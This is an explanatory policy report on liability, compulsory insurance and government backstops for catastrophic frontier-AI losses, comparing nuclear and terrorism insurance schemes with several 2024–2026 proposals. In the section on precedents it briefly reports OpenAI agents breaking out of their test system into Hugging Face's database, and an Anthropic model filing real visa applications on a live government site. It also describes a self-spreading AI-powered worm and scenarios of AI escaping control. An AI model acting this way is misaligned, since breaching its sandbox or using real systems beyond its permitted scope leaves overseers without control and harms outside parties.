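A backstop can preserve some of a firm's incentive to reduce risk by leaving it a substantial retention. If the firm in the earlier example had to pay the first $2 billion of damage, halving the risk would be worth $1 million a year to it, compared with $79,000 for the pool member. Making the firm pay a share of all the damage would also reward it for limiting the severity of an accident. Suppose a stronger containment building would cut the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion without making an accident less likely. The firm would save nothing under a fixed $2 billion retention, but would save $2.5 million a year on average if it had to pay 5 percent of the total.

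However, a retention cannot exceed what a firm owns, so a company with $10 billion would still refuse the $20 million safety measure. An annual charge that reflects the risk can give the firm a stronger incentive, because the firm pays it while still solvent. Where nobody knows the odds well enough to set such a charge, inspectors can require the measure as a condition of cover.

Moss proposes requiring private insurers to offer disaster cover, so that the firms setting prices have money at risk. They could pass up to 80 percent of the risk to a federal reinsurer, along with the same percentage of the premium. An insurer that passed on the full 80 percent and charged $1 million a year for cover with an expected cost of $2 million would still lose an average of $200,000 a year. This would discourage careless pricing, and the government would collect a premium instead of providing a free guarantee.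 The proposal would help less with the rarest disasters, where an insurer might collect premiums for decades before discovering that they were too low.

Recovering the money from the industry protects taxpayers, but it encourages care only if firms know about the charge beforehand and can influence one another. American reactor operators meet both conditions. Businesses that would pay a terrorism surcharge also know about it, but a shop in Ohio cannot influence security at an office tower in New York. Japan's other utilities did not know beforehand that they would be charged.

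An expiry date gives the government a chance to reduce its share of the risk as private cover grows. Trout recommends either such a date or terms that gradually shift more of the risk to private companies. Congress reduced the government's share in its early renewals of the terrorism programme, but not in the 2019 renewal, and the next Price-Anderson deadline is in 2065. Deadlines also give everyone who benefits from a backstop a regular occasion to lobby. The federal nuclear indemnity shrank more dependably because each new reactor in the operators' pool reduced it without another vote in Congress.

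## Proposals for a government backstop for frontier AI

Since 2024, lawyers, researchers and insurers have published several plans to cover the cost of a catastrophe caused by frontier AI. Most borrow from nuclear or terrorism insurance. The plans differ in how much of the cost developers would pay and in whether careful developers would pay less.

The plans respond to a shortage of cover. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its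 own funds.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the shortage to pass. They point out that many existing policies cover AI losses without mentioning them, and they predict that dedicated AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, but cover for very large incidents is still scarce, so the comparison is more reassuring about everyday losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice, than about catastrophes.

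### Limited liability with compulsory insurance

Cristian Trout wrote two papers on the problem in 2024 as an independent researcher. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* deals with "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon) or the infrastructure affected. The developer of the model would be liable on three terms:

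- Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
- It would be exclusive, so victims could not sue other companies, such as a business that used the model.
- It would be limited by a cap.

Because the definition includes near misses, strict liability could apply to an accident that did little damage. The paper does not specify who would decide whether such an accident could easily have become a catastrophe.

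Trout wants a cap on liability because premiums for unlimited liability would be unaffordable. He also expects that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers to build less, but not to take more care. That is a guess about their behaviour, and building less is sometimes the right response, because a developer should not build a new model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits.

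Insurers would struggle to cover $200 billion, which is a quarter of the capital that reinsurers hold worldwide and 400 times the private cover at an American nuclear site. A cap that high would need backing from an industry pool or a government.

The paper proposes compulsory insurance partly because developers are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the full damages for a catastrophe. The other reason is that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, a form of the winner's curse. Compulsory insurance would make that company pay a premium for a risk it would otherwise ignore.

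Trout also expects insurers to make developers safer. No insurer could carry the risk alone, so insurers would have to pool their money, as American nuclear insurers do. The pool would have no competitors to copy its work, so it could profit from funding safety research, inspecting developers and lobbying for stricter rules. The lack of competition could also let it overcharge, so Trout suggests regulating its premiums or encouraging developers to insure one another.

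### A federal fee for each training run

Trout's other 2024 paper proposes that the federal government indemnify developers for losses that no insurer could carry, and charge them a fee each time they train a large model. Participation would be compulsory above a threshold of effective compute, which is the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency.

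A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts would estimate the odds in a survey. Suppose the agency put the damage from one disaster at $1 trillion, and the experts thought a run of a certain size had a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to it. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million.

No government could compensate anyone after human extinction, and Trout accepts that states are judgment-proof against such risks too. For those risks, the fee would only be a tax on dangerous training and would not buy any insurance.

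Trout offers the fee as an alternative to a proposal by Gabriel Weil, a law professor. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages when AI causes a smaller harm linked to an uninsurable risk. For example, a company whose model escaped its control and did $10 million of damage might owe far more than that, because the same failure could have been much worse. Trout objects that such awards might be unconstitutional, that there may be few suitable smaller accidents before a catastrophe, and that juries would have to guess how likely a catastrophe had been. Every developer would pay the fee before any accident happened.

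However, the fee has a weakness that Trout identifies in the old federal charge for reactors, which depended only on their maximum output. The paper recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, and its sample survey question covers only compute. Two developers that used the same effective compute would pay the same fee, even if one had much better safeguards. To reward safeguards, the survey would need a separate question about each developer. A fee on training also wouldn't reflect what happened later, such as how well the developer protected the finished model from theft.

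### How the survey would reward honesty

Nobody can check an expert's estimate of a disaster that has never happened. Trout therefore proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004, which pays people for honest answers without knowing the true one. It would work as follows:

1. The government asks each expert a question with a fixed set of answers. For example, does a training run of a given size have more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a specified disaster within five years?
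2. Each expert answers, and also predicts what share of the other experts will choose each answer.
3. The government compares the actual share for each answer with the average prediction. The answer's information score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, so an answer that is more common than people expected scores above zero.
4. Each expert receives the score of the answer they chose, plus a second score for predicting the others' answers accurately.
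5. The government converts the total into money.

Suppose the experts predict that 20 percent will answer yes, but 30 percent do. The information score is log(30 ÷ 20), or about 0.41, for yes and log(70 ÷ 80), or about −0.13, for no. At $10,000 a point, each expert who answered yes gains about $4,100 and each who answered no loses about $1,300, before adding the score for their predictions.

This scoring method rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results should expect some colleagues to have seen similar ones, and should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, which includes predictions from people who have not seen such results. Answering "yes" then gives that expert the best expected score. The argument works only if each expert believes that a large enough majority of the others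 will answer honestly.

The method also needs experts to rely on their own knowledge when they predict the others' answers. If they had all just read a poll of the same group, no answer would be surprisingly common. Trout would forbid participants from running their own polls shortly before the official one. Outsiders also publish surveys of AI researchers fairly often, which could cause the same problem.

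A more basic limit is that the scores measure honesty, not accuracy. If most experts sincerely share a mistaken view of the danger, they will earn good scores and the fee will be wrong. Trout argues that the survey would still use more information than an official estimate, because developers could reveal how dangerous they thought a model was without disclosing technical secrets.

### Developers' reasons to lie

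Trout wants developers to take part in the survey because they know the most about their own models, but they would also pay the fee, which gives them a reason to understate the risk. Suppose a developer is one of 100 respondents and the fee is proportional to the average estimate. If the other 99 all gave the same estimate, the developer could cut a $500 million fee by $5 million by reporting zero risk instead of matching them. A survey payment of a few thousand dollars would not prevent that.

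The paper suggests raising the survey payments dramatically, or leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. It also proposes having independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fining respondents who collude, and rewarding people who report them.

If a developer's answer is left out of the calculation of its own fee, the developer cannot lower that fee by understating the risk. However, the answer would still affect competitors' fees, so the developer would gain by exaggerating the risk. Trout sees this rivalry as useful because it would make it hard for developers to sustain an agreement to give low estimates. But the rule alone does not make honesty a developer's best strategy, so the survey payments and the independent majority would have to do that.

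### Matching money for safety research

Trout recommends spending some of the fees on research that helps developers reduce the risk. Each developer would rather let a competitor pay for such research, since all of them can use the results. To overcome this, the government would add to developers' contributions under a formula called quadratic financing:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

Each c is one developer's contribution to a project. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, bringing the total to $16 million. Public money therefore goes mainly to projects that several developers find useful.

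The formula also rewards cheating. A developer that divided its $4 million among four false names would collect the same $12 million, and developers could agree to support one another's favourite projects. Because there are only a few frontier developers, officials could probably catch the false names, but they might miss the agreements. Trout calls for more tests of the matching formula and the survey method before governments rely on them.

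### Plans with several layers

Under other proposals, the government would pay only for losses that exceed private coverage. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance, creating an industry-run pool for recurring losses, and having the federal government reinsure the rarest and largest ones. Developers would have to meet safety conditions to be insured, and officials could revise the eligibility rules as the technology changed. Stetler presents this as an alternative to rigid regulation or licensing.

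Stetler's pool would cover recurring AI losses and might pay out every year, whereas reactor operators pay for one another's accidents only when the damage exceeds $500 million. Frequent payouts would teach the pool's members a lot about ordinary failures, but those are also the failures private insurers handle best. If the pool covered only such failures, taxpayers would start paying at a lower level of damage than they would with a nuclear-style pool.

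*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) also starts from the Price-Anderson Act and adds a pricing model and government oversight. The proposal extends beyond frontier AI to technologies such as medical risk tools and self-driving cars. Most car crashes are separate events that insurers can pool. A government layer would be easier to justify for a fault shared by thousands of vehicles, because one software update could cause thousands of crashes.

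*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an outline from the insurance industry, argues that a market for insuring everyday AI failures should come first and will prepare insurers for larger ones. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents that meet its safety standard. The 37 contributors include staff of AIUC, Anthropic, OpenAI, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim. Many of them would gain business from a larger insurance market.

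For catastrophes, the report outlines a scheme in which private insurance pays first, the AI industry second and the government last. CSIS puts the private layer at about $500 million and the industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $25 billion pool equally, each could owe $5 billion, about thirty times what a nuclear operator owes for one reactor, so they would have a much stronger reason to monitor one another than reactor operators do.

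Trout and colleagues think a government backstop would prevent an AI disaster from leading to an economic crisis. They estimate that $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew AI cover, as they withdrew terrorism cover after September 11. The larger figure depends on how businesses and investors would react, so it is much less certain than the claim that a slowdown and a loss of cover would add to the damage.

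In return for a backstop, the government could demand better security, more openness from developers and regular premiums. The report also suggests that officials could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computer networks. Private insurers could not run those tests themselves, so the scores might help them price the risk more accurately even if the government never paid a claim.

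### Preparing a backstop but delaying it

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop now but introduce it only after other steps have produced better information about gaps in private cover. The government would start with a database of AI incidents. Companies could report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, but a law would require reports of severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, state and federal officials would map which AI losses insurers exclude.

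The eventual law would define in advance the kind of model failure that qualifies, the total loss at which federal payments begin, and the official who certifies the event. In support, CSIS cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They did not settle until January 2024. A clear definition would be harder to write for AI, since a catastrophe might involve several models as well as criminals who misused them.

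CSIS adds that if private insurance develops well, the backstop will never pay out and will therefore cost nothing. However, like the nuclear liability cap, a free guarantee would be a subsidy even if it never paid out, and it could lead developers to take less care. The CSIS proposal reduces this danger by using industry money before federal money, but it does not set a price for the federal guarantee.

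The CSIS report recommends independent verification organisations, which are licensed private auditors of AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored the report. The debate over these auditors matters for a backstop because the government would need someone to check that developers met its conditions.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead favours compulsory liability insurance, because auditors whom developers choose and pay may be lenient. CSIS replies that governments would license the auditors and that an insurer relying on their work would still have its own money at risk. The second safeguard does not apply to losses above the insurer's limit, because the government would be relying on the audit and covering those losses with taxpayers' money.

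| Plan | Who pays first | Who pays next | Who pays for the largest losses | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's two 2024 papers together | Developers' insurers | No separate layer | The government, through an indemnity | Buy insurance, pay a fee for each large training run and answer the survey |
| Stetler | Private insurers | An industry pool, for recurring losses | The government, through reinsurance | Buy insurance and meet the eligibility rules |
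| Trout and colleagues | Private insurers | The AI industry, possibly through a mutual | The government | Meet security and disclosure rules, and possibly pay premiums |
| CSIS | Each company, through a private retention | An industry pool | The government | Bear part of the loss before federal money is available |

### The federal layer that nuclear law no longer has

Two of these plans rely on an outdated account of nuclear insurance. Trout and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act as a three-tier scheme in which the government covers the top tier, and CSIS writes that the federal government backs the operators' insurance and their pool. But the federal indemnity for large reactors ended in 1982. If damages exceed what the operators pay, victims now have only a promise that Congress will consider what to do.

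Copying the present Act would therefore give frontier AI an industry pool, a liability cap and no government layer. Both reports propose something closer to the 1957 version, with a much larger share for the industry. They therefore cannot cite today's nuclear industry as proof that a standing federal layer is necessary, though this does not make their plans worse.

Trout and colleagues also note that the Act has earned the government a modest profit. It made that profit because no accident at a commercial reactor ever reached the federal layer, so the profit is weak evidence that the fee matched the risk.

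### Compulsory cover through a mutual

The government could also require AI developers to carry insurance without necessarily paying for losses itself. In December 2025, Trout proposed such a requirement for the few companies at the frontier, limited to a short list of catastrophic harms. Insurers might refuse to sell that cover, and Trout does not want a shortage of insurance to halt AI development. The government would therefore encourage the companies to insure one another through a mutual insurer, like the one that covers nuclear plants. If they did not, it could make insurance companies offer the cover through a joint underwriting association.

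The insurance would be compulsory, but developers would not have to get it from the mutual. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, expects a joint underwriting association to charge more and have worse relations with developers, which gives developers a reason to set up their own insurer first. According to the article, the research was done before Trout joined AIUC, and AIUC did not fund it.

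Members of the mutual would pay premiums based on their risk and the scale of their activity. Even if the mutual could not tell which developers were careful, a premium that rose with the number of users would make rapid expansion more expensive. American law already protects insurers from many antitrust claims, but the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a competing developer.

Trout opposes letting developers rely on captive insurers. A large company might prefer one because it could keep control of its premiums and secrets. But a captive can pay claims only with its owner's money unless it buys reinsurance, and its managers can't effectively discipline the owner. Smaller developers might not be able to afford one.

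*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes that the mutual also enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research. Peer reviews could produce lessons that lawsuits do not, because most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation. Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for AIUC.

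A mutual's main weakness is that its members are in the same business. An AI catastrophe could make investors abandon the whole industry just when the members had to pay for the damage. Trout and colleagues accept that traditional insurers cannot be expected to supply most of the money, so the mutual would have to collect a large reserve beforehand, sell some of the risk to investors or have a government backstop.

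### Shared liability and catastrophe bonds

An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, which collect money from healthy insurers to pay the customers of a failed one. If a developer caused $100 billion of damage and could pay only $40 billion, five other developers sharing the rest equally would each owe $12 billion.

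Unlike in the nuclear pool, the company that caused the accident would pay all it could before the others paid anything. That company would still have a strong reason to be careful, and its competitors would have a reason to monitor it. But no company would pay a premium in advance, so a developer that underestimated the danger would feel little pressure until an accident occurred. The other companies might also fail if their shares of the cost were large enough.

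AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds to cover AI disasters, which would bring in money from outside the industry. A developer that sold $1 billion of bonds and paid investors 8 percent a year for the risk would spend $80 million a year on cover. The price would also give the government a rough upper limit on the annual odds of the disaster (8 percent here), as the price of private reinsurance does for terrorism cover in Britain. Regulators could require developers to buy such cover.

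Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds would be enough on their own. Investors must put up the full amount in advance, which makes the cover expensive. Such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Investors also know much less about the models than developers do. Someone would have to inspect the developers and estimate the risk before the bonds could be sold, so bonds would supplement an insurer's work rather than replace it.

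### Yearly estimates for invented disasters

A government could also begin by asking insurers what an AI catastrophe would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes an AI version of the Treasury's terrorism data call. Each year officials might describe a different event, such as the release of a pathogen that AI helped design or the collapse of a financial system. Insurers would work out who would pay for the damage.

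RAND has run war games in which people lose control of AI systems. Such games show what decisions people might face but do not usually estimate total losses. Carpenter and colleagues want to combine war games with loss estimates, so that policymakers would have both a detailed scenario and an estimate of the losses. Policymakers could use the scenario to look for precautions even if the estimate was only approximate.

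The government can require almost the whole insurance industry to take part. The terrorism data call involved an estimated 700 or more insurers in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's of London. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. The method can also handle very large events. One of the programme's scenarios, an attack on nuclear plants with a large release of radiation, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

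Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe might spread around the world and set off others, which would make it much harder to describe than a bomb in one city. They respond that a pathogen or cyberattack does familiar kinds of damage whether or not AI was involved. The method is therefore most useful for disasters in which AI helps people do harm that insurers have studied. It is less useful for an AI system that escapes human control, because nobody knows how far the damage would extend.

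The exclusions now spreading through corporate insurance could also distort the results of an AI exercise. If it counted only the claims that insurers would have to pay, its totals could fall even while the danger grew. Officials would need to ask about uninsured losses as well. Insurers may not be able to estimate those losses well because, according to CSIS, they collect little information about how their customers use AI.

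Like the terrorism data call, the exercise would not show how likely a disaster was. The incident database that CSIS recommends would provide evidence of how often ordinary failures happen, but little evidence about the rarest ones. A government would still need expert judgement or the prices that investors demand to estimate how likely those are.

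## How far the precedents fit frontier AI

The plans for frontier AI borrow most heavily from nuclear power, where an accident happens at a licensed site with a known operator. Two incidents in 2026 suggest how an AI accident might differ. In the summer, OpenAI agents broke out of the system they were being tested in and into the database of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website because the practice form it was meant to use had failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them.

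### Tracing an accident to one company

The developers were clearly responsible in both incidents because they were still testing the models. Responsibility is harder to assign once other companies use a model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the firm is probably liable at home, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is liable too.

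A harder case is one in which no company operates the model. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that could change its strategy as it spread. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider this more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. The models ran locally, so no operator could have switched them off or paid for the damage.

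Defenders of the nuclear model can reply that reactor operators also pay for their suppliers' mistakes, so channelling never required the operator to be the only party at fault. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, takes a step toward channelling. It would make developers liable for defective designs, and a company that only deployed the system could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

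The reply is convincing for models that developers run on their own servers, because the developers can keep records and cut off a dangerous customer. It is much weaker for models that anyone can download. The developer cannot withdraw these models, other people may have altered them, and the developer may be in a country that has no pool.

### Defining the event

Instruments can measure the radiation that a reactor accident releases, but an AI accident may look like several other kinds of loss. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They point out that a fake video of an executive could lead to a claim under a crime policy or a cyber policy. The insurer may also have to decide whether AI caused the loss, was a tool someone used, or was only part of the background.

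Regulators have had similar trouble. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A mistake about reporting has minor consequences, but if billions of dollars depended on the definition, companies and victims would fight over it in court.

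CSIS proposes settling the definition in advance. Alternatively, a law could base the trigger on total losses, regardless of cause, as in the proposed federal cyber programme. That would be easier to administer, but charging AI developers for the cover would be harder to justify because many of the losses would have nothing to do with them.

### Misuse by other people

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) write in *Catastrophic Liability* that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operator's security was inadequate. They want AI companies to be responsible for misuse of their systems in the same way. But a reactor operator can keep almost everyone off its site, while an AI developer sells access to the public and cannot know every customer's intentions.

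The airlines of 2001 are a closer match for AI developers, since they also served the public and some of their passengers were hijackers. But the lawsuits against them settled before trial, so the precedent offers little guidance on how much care developers owe.

Insurers commonly cover harm done by strangers, and terrorism policies exist for that purpose, so misuse does not make AI uninsurable. Developers can also refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious patterns, which supports making them pay when their safeguards were poor. Whether they should pay is less clear when a criminal splits a plan into harmless-looking questions and puts them to several companies' models.

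### Losses that cross borders

AI resembles a pandemic more than a nuclear reactor in how widely losses could spread. Radiation can cross a border, but the worst damage usually falls near the plant. Copies of one AI model may run in dozens of countries, so a single fault could cause losses in all of them on the same day. Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few models the clearest new problem for insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that affected many.

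Victims abroad would also be unsure which court could hear their claims and which country's law applied. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead. Tran uses this case to show how complicated even a small cross-border dispute can be.

A national pool would have to decide whether to pay foreign victims. Suppose an accident does $60 billion of damage, half of it abroad, and the pool has $15 billion. Domestic victims would receive 50 cents per dollar of damage if the pool paid only them, and 25 cents if it paid everyone. Foreign victims who received nothing could still sue in their own courts, and an American liability cap might not protect the developer's assets in those countries.

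Defenders of a backstop for frontier AI can point to the nuclear liability treaties, in which countries have agreed on who pays. A government could also start with domestic losses, which are most of what the American terrorism programme covers. Tran doubts that countries competing over AI would agree on a treaty, and questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good.

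### Inspection standards

Nuclear insurers can compare a plant with federal rules and the practices of other plants. AI has few comparable standards. In October 2026, American agencies published practices for handling incidents during training, but these are voluntary. Companies still decide what to report, when and how, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident.

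The nuclear industry also began without good inspection. Its peer inspections began 22 years after the Price-Anderson Act, so defenders can argue that a pool and its standards could develop together. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body certify developers' safety practices and that certified developers receive a liability cap in return.

Frontier AI may soon have standards bodies and outside auditors. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models, similar to Finra, which polices American stockbrokers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that in October Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, could let the industry set up its own body for safety standards. Reuters reported in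 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor can check whether a company follows a standard, but nobody yet has much evidence about which precautions would prevent an AI catastrophe.

Shared liability alone may not lead companies to inspect one another, since reactor operators already shared liability but began inspections only after Three Mile Island. Trout notes that they also started paying premiums in advance to a mutual insurer at that time. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is still very far from matching the nuclear institute.

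### Doubts about insurers as safety regulators

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), draw their lessons from cybersecurity, where insurers have done little to make customers safer. Trout lists other failures documented by critics of regulation by insurance. Some insurers underpriced their policies to win market share, and some encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

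Trout replies that the results depend on the kind of insurer and the kind of risk. A single mutual that covered a few developers would have no competitor to undercut it, and its members would lose money if it overlooked a dangerous company. He expects much less benefit from insuring everyday product failures, because customers already punish companies for those.

Even so, he doubts that the money at stake is the main influence on developers. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. In his view, the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more. If he is right, premiums would influence developers less than an insurer's power to refuse cover or demand specific precautions, and that power depends on the government making cover compulsory.

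### What six companies could pay

The American nuclear pool can raise about $15 billion, or $158 million for each of 95 reactors. In a pool of six AI companies, the number that joined the White House's voluntary safety accord in 2026, each would owe $2.5 billion to raise the same amount. A utility with sixteen reactors would owe about as much, so the sum is not unusual for a large company.

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. The largest single policies pay out in the low billions, and a few companies hold several. A pool the size of the nuclear one would therefore raise less than insurers might in theory provide, although AI developers now have far less cover than that.

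The table shows what equal shares of larger pools would cost, compared with OpenAI's third-quarter 2026 revenue, which was $10 billion according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

| Total raised | Each company's share | OpenAI revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $2.5 billion | 3 weeks |
| $20 billion | $3.3 billion | 1 month |
| $100 billion | $16.7 billion | 5 months |
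| $200 billion | $33.3 billion | 10 months |
| $1 trillion | $167 billion | 50 months |

OpenAI could not just pay out of its revenue, because it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. It depends on investors to cover its losses. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars when Trout examined their accounts in July 2025. He concluded that a $20 billion liability would be very unlikely to bankrupt any of these four companies but could bankrupt many of the startups. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money, if investors were willing. Anthropic has since filed for a stock market listing, which would give it another way to raise money.

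Trout's test only considers losses up to the limit of commercial insurance. His conclusion that a shortage of assets is not the industry's main problem is reasonable for a $20 billion loss, but even the largest companies might be unable to pay for a $1 trillion loss.

The companies would also have to pay just when they might be losing revenue. After Fukushima, nearly all of Japan's reactors closed for several years. If a government suspended frontier models for six months after a disaster, OpenAI would lose $20 billion of revenue at its recent rate, eight times its share of a $15 billion pool. Japan's utilities could recover their contributions through regulated electricity prices, but AI companies have no such guaranteed income, and their customers might leave.

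A small pool is also fragile. If the company that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other five would supply only $12.5 billion. If two more failed, the pool would raise $7.5 billion. In the nuclear pool, the failure of a company with one reactor would remove about 1 percent of the money.

Collecting the money beforehand would reduce this problem. Six companies that each paid $250 million a year would build up $15 billion in ten years, before interest. If a disaster happened in the third year, the fund would hold only $4.5 billion, so the pool would still need reinsurance or a government loan at first.

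### Losses that a pool cannot pay

An industry pool might cover a loss of $15 billion to $20 billion, such as a serious cyberattack or the failure of a widely used model. It could cover more if the largest technology companies paid according to their size.

Only a state could pay for much larger losses. The United States spent about $800 billion on forgiven pandemic loans to small businesses, which shows that a rich country can raise such sums quickly. If the United States borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent interest, it would pay about $58 billion a year for thirty years. A smaller country might not be able to borrow so much, especially if the same disaster had damaged its economy.

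Liability cannot deter a developer from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be compensated, but a charge in advance still can. Trout would spend the money on managing other disruption from AI as well as on safety work. He also expects precautions against insurable catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two have the same causes. Shared causes seem likely for a stolen model or an engineered pathogen, but less likely for a failure not preceded by smaller incidents.

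However, a charge equal to the full expected loss would soon become impossible to pay. At $5 million a life, the value the Congressional Budget Office used for nuclear accidents, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $40 quadrillion. If a training run had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing them, the charge would be $4 trillion. Even at 1 in 10 million, it would be $4 billion. At the higher odds, the charge would amount to a ban, so a government that believed those odds would do better to forbid the training run. A smaller charge could still make developers weigh the risk and could pay for research, but paying it would not show that the remaining danger was acceptable.

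### Whether a government would rescue AI companies

In a November 2025 podcast interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman about government insurance for AI. Altman expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort, though he did not expect it to write policies as it had for nuclear power. That week, OpenAI's finance chief caused a separate controversy by suggesting a federal guarantee for data-centre financing. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted such guarantees, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that made bad decisions. He said his earlier remark was about catastrophes too large for anyone but a government to handle, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

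Paying victims and rescuing a company are different policies, but they can be hard to separate. Japan's government said it was protecting Fukushima's victims, and gave TEPCO the money to pay them. If a government paid the claims against an AI developer after a disaster, it would also be saving the developer's shareholders, unless it took their shares or put the company through bankruptcy first.

Trout thinks charity hazard could arise in frontier AI if a disaster would be large enough to force an emergency response and the government considers the industry vital to the economy or national security. He considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes that experts warn about. The second looks increasingly likely to be met, since administrations of both parties have treated AI as strategically important.

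The government might help a developer without bailing it out, by containing the damage at its own expense, supporting victims, or giving the developer favourable loans and contracts. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that such help was quite limited. The companies responsible still relied on the government's emergency services and money at first, even if they ultimately repaid the cost.

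He adds that a public backlash would make a rescue less likely, because a government that wanted to restrict the industry would have less reason to save it. But after Fukushima, Japan closed its reactors and kept TEPCO in business, which suggests that a government can do both.

One developer may also be easier to replace than TEPCO was. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025 and said other companies would replace any that failed. That position is credible if one startup runs out of money, but less so if a disaster frightens investors away from every developer at once, or if hospitals and banks depend on the failed company's models. Even then, a court could keep the models running while shareholders lost their investment, as one did with Japan Airlines' flights.

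### The American government's position in late 2026

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected what he called a "liability shield" for AI companies. A safety researcher at Anthropic had recently put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at up to 10 percent. Bessent accused the labs of warning about extinction while asking the government to take over their liability (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He said the government could not "absolve you of responsibility", and blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face breach. In October he repeated that the labs must take responsibility for their risks (Stan 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

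Bessent and Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts have doubts, because current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak to cover harm by AI agents. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how courts should divide responsibility between the developer and the user who gave the instructions. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security considers it unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm at all.

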